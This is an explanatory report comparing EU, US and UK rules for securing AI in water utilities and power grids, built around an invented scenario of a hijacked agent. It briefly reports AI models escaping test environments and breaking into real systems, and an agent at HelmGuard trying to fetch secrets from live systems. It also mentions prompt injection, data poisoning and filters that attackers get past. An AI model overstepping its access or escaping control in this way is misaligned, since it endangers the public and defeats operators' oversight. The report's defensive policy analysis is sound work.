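If the example utility were in the EU, its anomaly detector would probably be high-risk, because it warns staff about unsafe water. The 2024 Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. But it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a supplier who sold the same detector only for finding intruders might avoid the duties.

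A bad schedule can empty a reservoir and leave firefighters without water, so the scheduling model should count as a safety component even if its supplier describes it as a tool for saving energy. The supplier might reply that an operator approves each schedule and that a float switch would start the pumps in time. The definition of a safety component doesn't specify whether to judge the model with or without such protections.

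Suppose the agent's supplier sold it for office work and the utility connected it to the SCADA server. The utility would become the agent's provider under Article 25 and take on a developer's duties, because it gave the agent a new, high-risk purpose. The original supplier would normally have to hand over technical documents, disclose known ways the system fails and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The utility should therefore read the supplier's terms before connecting the agent to the plant, or it may have to prove the security of a model it cannot inspect.

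### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- poisoning of the training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
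- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 covers attempts to alter an AI system's use. This clearly includes a hidden instruction that makes an agent change a set-point, although the article does not use the term "prompt injection". It also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust against faults. It sets no numerical threshold for resistance to attacks or faults, so a provider and an inspector could disagree about whether a 2% attack success rate is acceptable.

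Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The first citation for the AI Act came on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's newsletter *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). That standard covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17. The Commission had not yet cited the planned standard for AI cybersecurity, draft prEN 18282. The EU gave the late standards as one reason for amending the Act.

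Providers must also design high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and operators must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A utility should keep its logs longer, since the TRITON attackers spent at least a year on their target's network before they reached the safety system.

The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or override its output and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

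If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, or within two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. An operator who discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. White & Case notes that the postponement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, and the reporting duty is in another chapter. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

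Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What European operators must do already

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity that member states had to turn into national law by October 2024, although many were late. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater and health. It applies to all the network and information systems an organisation uses to provide its services, so it covers the example utility's detector, scheduling model and agent, even though it has no separate chapter on AI.

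Operators must assess their risks and take proportionate measures, including access control, supplier security, staff training, backups, incident handling and plans for keeping the service running. Senior managers must approve these measures and supervise their use, and member states must be able to hold them liable if they fail to do so.

After becoming aware of a significant incident, the operator has to send:

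- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within a month of that notification

An incident can be significant even if it was only capable of causing severe disruption. In the invented attack on the utility, the operator had two independent signals by 02:30 on Saturday. If the reporting period began then, the early warning was due by 02:30 on Sunday and the fuller notification by 02:30 on Tuesday. Without the crew's visit, the reservoir would have run dry at about 07:00 on Saturday. A utility could meet every reporting deadline and still fail to stop the damage, though a prompt warning could help other utilities with the same supplier.

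NIS2 excludes public bodies that work in public security or law enforcement, so a dispatch centre run by the police may fall outside it. After the AI Act amendment took effect, White & Case reported that proposed changes to NIS2 were still being negotiated.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a newer duty on suppliers of software and connected equipment. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They must also inform affected users, which gives a small utility some of the notice that its supplier contracts might not require. The Act's requirements for secure design apply from 11 December 2027.

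### The United States: strict rules for some operators

US rules depend heavily on who runs the system. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact.

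The memorandum gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum requirements for these AI systems or stop using them, unless they obtained a waiver. Agencies must test a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. These rules matter for federal dams and air traffic control, but they do not bind a city's water utility or a private power company.

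The high-voltage grid has its own binding rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the federal energy regulator approves and enforces them. The standards require grid companies to control access to important computer systems, manage changes and supplier risks, prepare for recovery, and report a qualifying cyber incident within an hour of identifying it.

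These standards generally cover a computer if its loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that controls generators directly could easily meet that test. A tool that plans reserves a day ahead might not, although an attacker could use it to leave the grid short of power the next afternoon. Most local distribution networks also fall outside the standards.

Water utilities face lighter federal duties. Under a 2018 law, a water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its automated systems, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that it has done both. The law does not prescribe particular protections, so a utility could comply by accurately describing the danger of a hijacked agent without installing any hard limits.

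A 2022 law directs CISA to require operators in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. This duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026, so an operator should check its current status before writing an incident plan.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies much of the technical detail. Federal agencies must use its general catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI through separate "overlays" for predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and other uses. The predictive-model overlay would suit the example utility's detector and scheduling model, and the single-agent overlay would suit its ticket agent. In December 2025 NIST also published a preliminary draft applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A utility can use this work voluntarily,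 but the drafts are a poor basis for a long contract because they may change.

Newer federal advice is mainly for companies that develop AI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The guidance responds to AI models that escaped from test environments and broke into real systems. It advises developers not to rely only on other AI systems to restrain the models they test, and to decide in advance when to shut down a test. A utility that uses AI to attack copies of its own models could follow the same advice.

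The document uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones used "AI", so anyone checking whether a later memorandum has replaced M-25-21 should search for both terms.

### The United Kingdom: existing duties and an unfinished Bill

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already bind operators of essential services in Britain, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. Operators must take appropriate and proportionate security measures. If an incident significantly affects the service, they must report it within 72 hours of learning about it. The regulations cover drinking water suppliers that serve 200,000 or more people, so the example utility, which serves 300,000, would be covered.

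The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules, but it was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Operators would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted the service.

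The Bill would cover many companies that operators depend on. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists larger companies that manage IT for others, most data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, and organisations that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of consumer appliances. Regulators could designate other suppliers as critical. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the Bill as introduced included penalties based on a company's turnover and a power for ministers to order specific measures against national security threats.

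IT suppliers and data centres would have to tell customers who were probably affected by an incident. An attacker could forge such a notice, for example to trick a technician into entering a key on a fake website. The utility should therefore agree with each supplier on a separate way to verify notices.

On 19 October, the UK government tabled a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help ministers learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller's *Cyber security* explains that the clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The clause does not specify how a utility should secure an agent. The government resisted a proposal for a "kill switch", which would have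 let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or became a weapon. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes the government's reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

The UK government also plans to ban operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. It intends to include the ban in a future National Security Bill. If the ban becomes law, a utility will not be able to legally pay to regain control of a locked system, so clean backups and manual operation will be more important.

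Britain has a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should share hashes of model components so that customers can verify those components, and operators should prepare plans for recovering from attacks on AI. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223.

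A buyer can make EN 304 223 binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. But it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a system that follows it is not presumed to meet Article 15.

### The status of the joint guidance

The two international documents that deal most directly with these risks are voluntary. CISA and eight partner agencies published the first in December 2025. It covers machine learning, language models and agents in operational technology, and the agencies "encourage" operators to follow it. ASD's ACSC and its partners published the second in May 2026. It mainly covers language-model agents in ordinary IT environments and advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. The example utility needs both documents because its agent runs on the office network but changes set-points in the plant.

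The guidance could still matter in an inspection. NIS2 requires measures that take into account the state of the art, and an inspector might reasonably ask why a utility ignored specific advice from its own national agency. A utility that departs from the guidance should record its reasons.

### From legal duties to evidence

The table lists the main duties, measures the example utility could use to help meet them, and evidence an inspector could reasonably request. The measures would not guarantee compliance, and the list of evidence is not official.

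| Duty | Who bears it | Security measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist poisoning, manipulated inputs and altered use (AI Act, from December 2027) | Provider | Hashes of training data, signed models, separate gauges, limits on the agent's tools | Attack tests on the version in use, including failures and repairs |
| Keep logs (AI Act, from December 2027) | Provider and operator | A separate identity for the AI and a log platform that it cannot change | One set-point change, chosen by the inspector, traced from ticket to controller |
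| Provide human oversight (AI Act, from December 2027) | Provider designs it, operator staffs it | Independent readings on the approval screen and a way to revoke the AI's access | Staff rota, training records and the share of planted bad proposals that staff refused |
| Control access and supplier risk (NIS2) | Operator | Least privilege, short-lived credentials, a bill of materials | A list of every supplier's access, with its owner and expiry date |
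| Keep the service running (NIS2) | Operator | Conventional scheduling program, manual operation, clean backups | Timed results of the last night exercise without the AI |
| Report incidents (NIS2) | Operator | Prepared forms and a named person on every shift | A practice report with the time of each step |
| Control changes to important grid computers (NERC standards) | Grid company | Comparison with a known good state | Differences found, each with an approved change request |
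| Test and monitor high-impact AI (M-25-21) | US federal agency | Staged tests and limits on damage | Impact assessment, test results and any waiver |

An inspector learns more by picking a specific change and asking the utility to trace it than by reading the utility's logging policy. A utility might have an excellent policy but be unable to find out who requested last Tuesday's pressure change. CISA warns that a reliable record of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one, so the utility should try to trace a few changes itself before it deploys the system.

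### What the rules leave open

Standards for AI security and for industrial security have largely developed separately. IEC 62443, the main international series for industrial control systems, covers topics such as network zones and access, and was not designed around learned models. EN 304 223 covers AI in general, but not the dynamics of a pump or a power grid. Neither gives engineers a method for deciding how low a hijacked model may let a reservoir fall. The joint guidance of December 2025 addresses some of this gap, but companies cannot be certified against it. ASD's ACSC also describes the standards relevant to agents as immature.

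None of the AI and cybersecurity rules described above sets a maximum time for detecting and stopping a hijacked AI system. Their deadlines are for reporting, and even one hour is longer than the 10 minutes in which low pressure could cut off the hospital. A single maximum for all systems would make little sense, because time to harm ranges from seconds on a power grid to hours at a reservoir. Regulators could instead require operators to show that their response time is shorter than the time to harm, or that a hard limit prevents the harm.

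A NERC standard on operating reserves generally gives grid operators 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after losing a large generator, whatever caused the loss. A water regulator could similarly set a minimum reservoir level, or a maximum time for restoring it, without mentioning AI.

Size thresholds create another gap, because they usually apply to one organisation at a time. Suppose eleven British companies each control 290 megawatts of appliances through the same supplier's AI. Each is below the Bill's 300-megawatt threshold, but together they control 3.19 gigawatts, more than the 3 gigawatts whose sudden loss caused the severe grid disturbance in the earlier example. Regulators could designate the shared supplier as critical only if it also served a regulated organisation. To identify this combined risk, they would need to add up the power controlled through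 each shared component.

Near misses may also go unreported. Miller, who writes for the radio station LBC, describes an agent at the company HelmGuard that tried to fetch secrets from live systems until other defences stopped it. The attempt caused no incident, so any report under the Bill would be voluntary. He also argues that a company that never monitored its agents cannot be said to have lost oversight of them. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

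### Binding rules or flexible guidance?

The economic argument for binding rules is that a utility pays for security but does not bear all the harm from an outage. If a hospital loses water, most of the harm falls on patients. Voluntary advice has also left simple weaknesses in place for years. In October 2026, attackers made refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets heat up and spoil food, though the attack did not involve a hijacked AI system. HSF Kramer reports that the head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed systems that anyone could reach from the internet, with weak passwords and no firewall. Strong passwords and firewalls are neither new nor expensive.

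Binding rules can also help small buyers. A utility with 40 employees can't make a large AI company disclose how its model fails, but the amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. Such a rule would also reduce the advantage of suppliers who save money by neglecting security.

Critics of the British plans want the duties to cover AI developers as well. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans announced on 12 October contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She warned that only the operators, who are the victims, might have to report incidents. The government tabled its AI amendment a week later, but a power to gather information addresses little of her criticism.

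The first argument against rigid rules is the burden of compliance. When the European Union amended the AI Act, it acknowledged that late standards and unfinished national arrangements had made this burden heavier than expected. At a small utility, the engineer who completes the compliance file is often the one who would otherwise install the second level gauge.

Legal challenges can also stop a rule entirely. In 2023, the EPA told US states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, partly because of its cost and how the agency had introduced it. The EPA withdrew the requirement within eight months, leaving utilities with voluntary advice instead.

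Detailed rules can become outdated as well. NERC requires companies to check the configuration of their most critical grid computers for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days. That was a reasonable interval for slow manual checks, but some AI-assisted intrusions now gain privileged access in under three hours. If a law had required a filter against prompt injection in early 2025, it might have been even worse, because researchers showed later that year that a determined attacker can easily get past such filters.

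These objections apply mostly to rules that prescribe a particular technology. They are weaker against a rule that requires operators to keep an independent way to stop the AI, test it under attack, and prove that the service can run without the AI. Such a rule would remain useful when models change, and operators could meet it with a float switch at one site and a safety controller at another.

A drawback of flexible duties is that inspectors must understand the plant well enough to challenge the operator's estimates. A utility could claim that a reservoir lasts six hours when it lasts three on a summer morning. Small operators may also prefer a short list of fixed requirements to an engineering study they cannot afford. Regulators could address both problems by requiring every operator to take a few inexpensive precautions, such as not exposing controllers to the internet and not sharing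 passwords, and requiring the engineering study only where an AI system's actions could cause serious harm.
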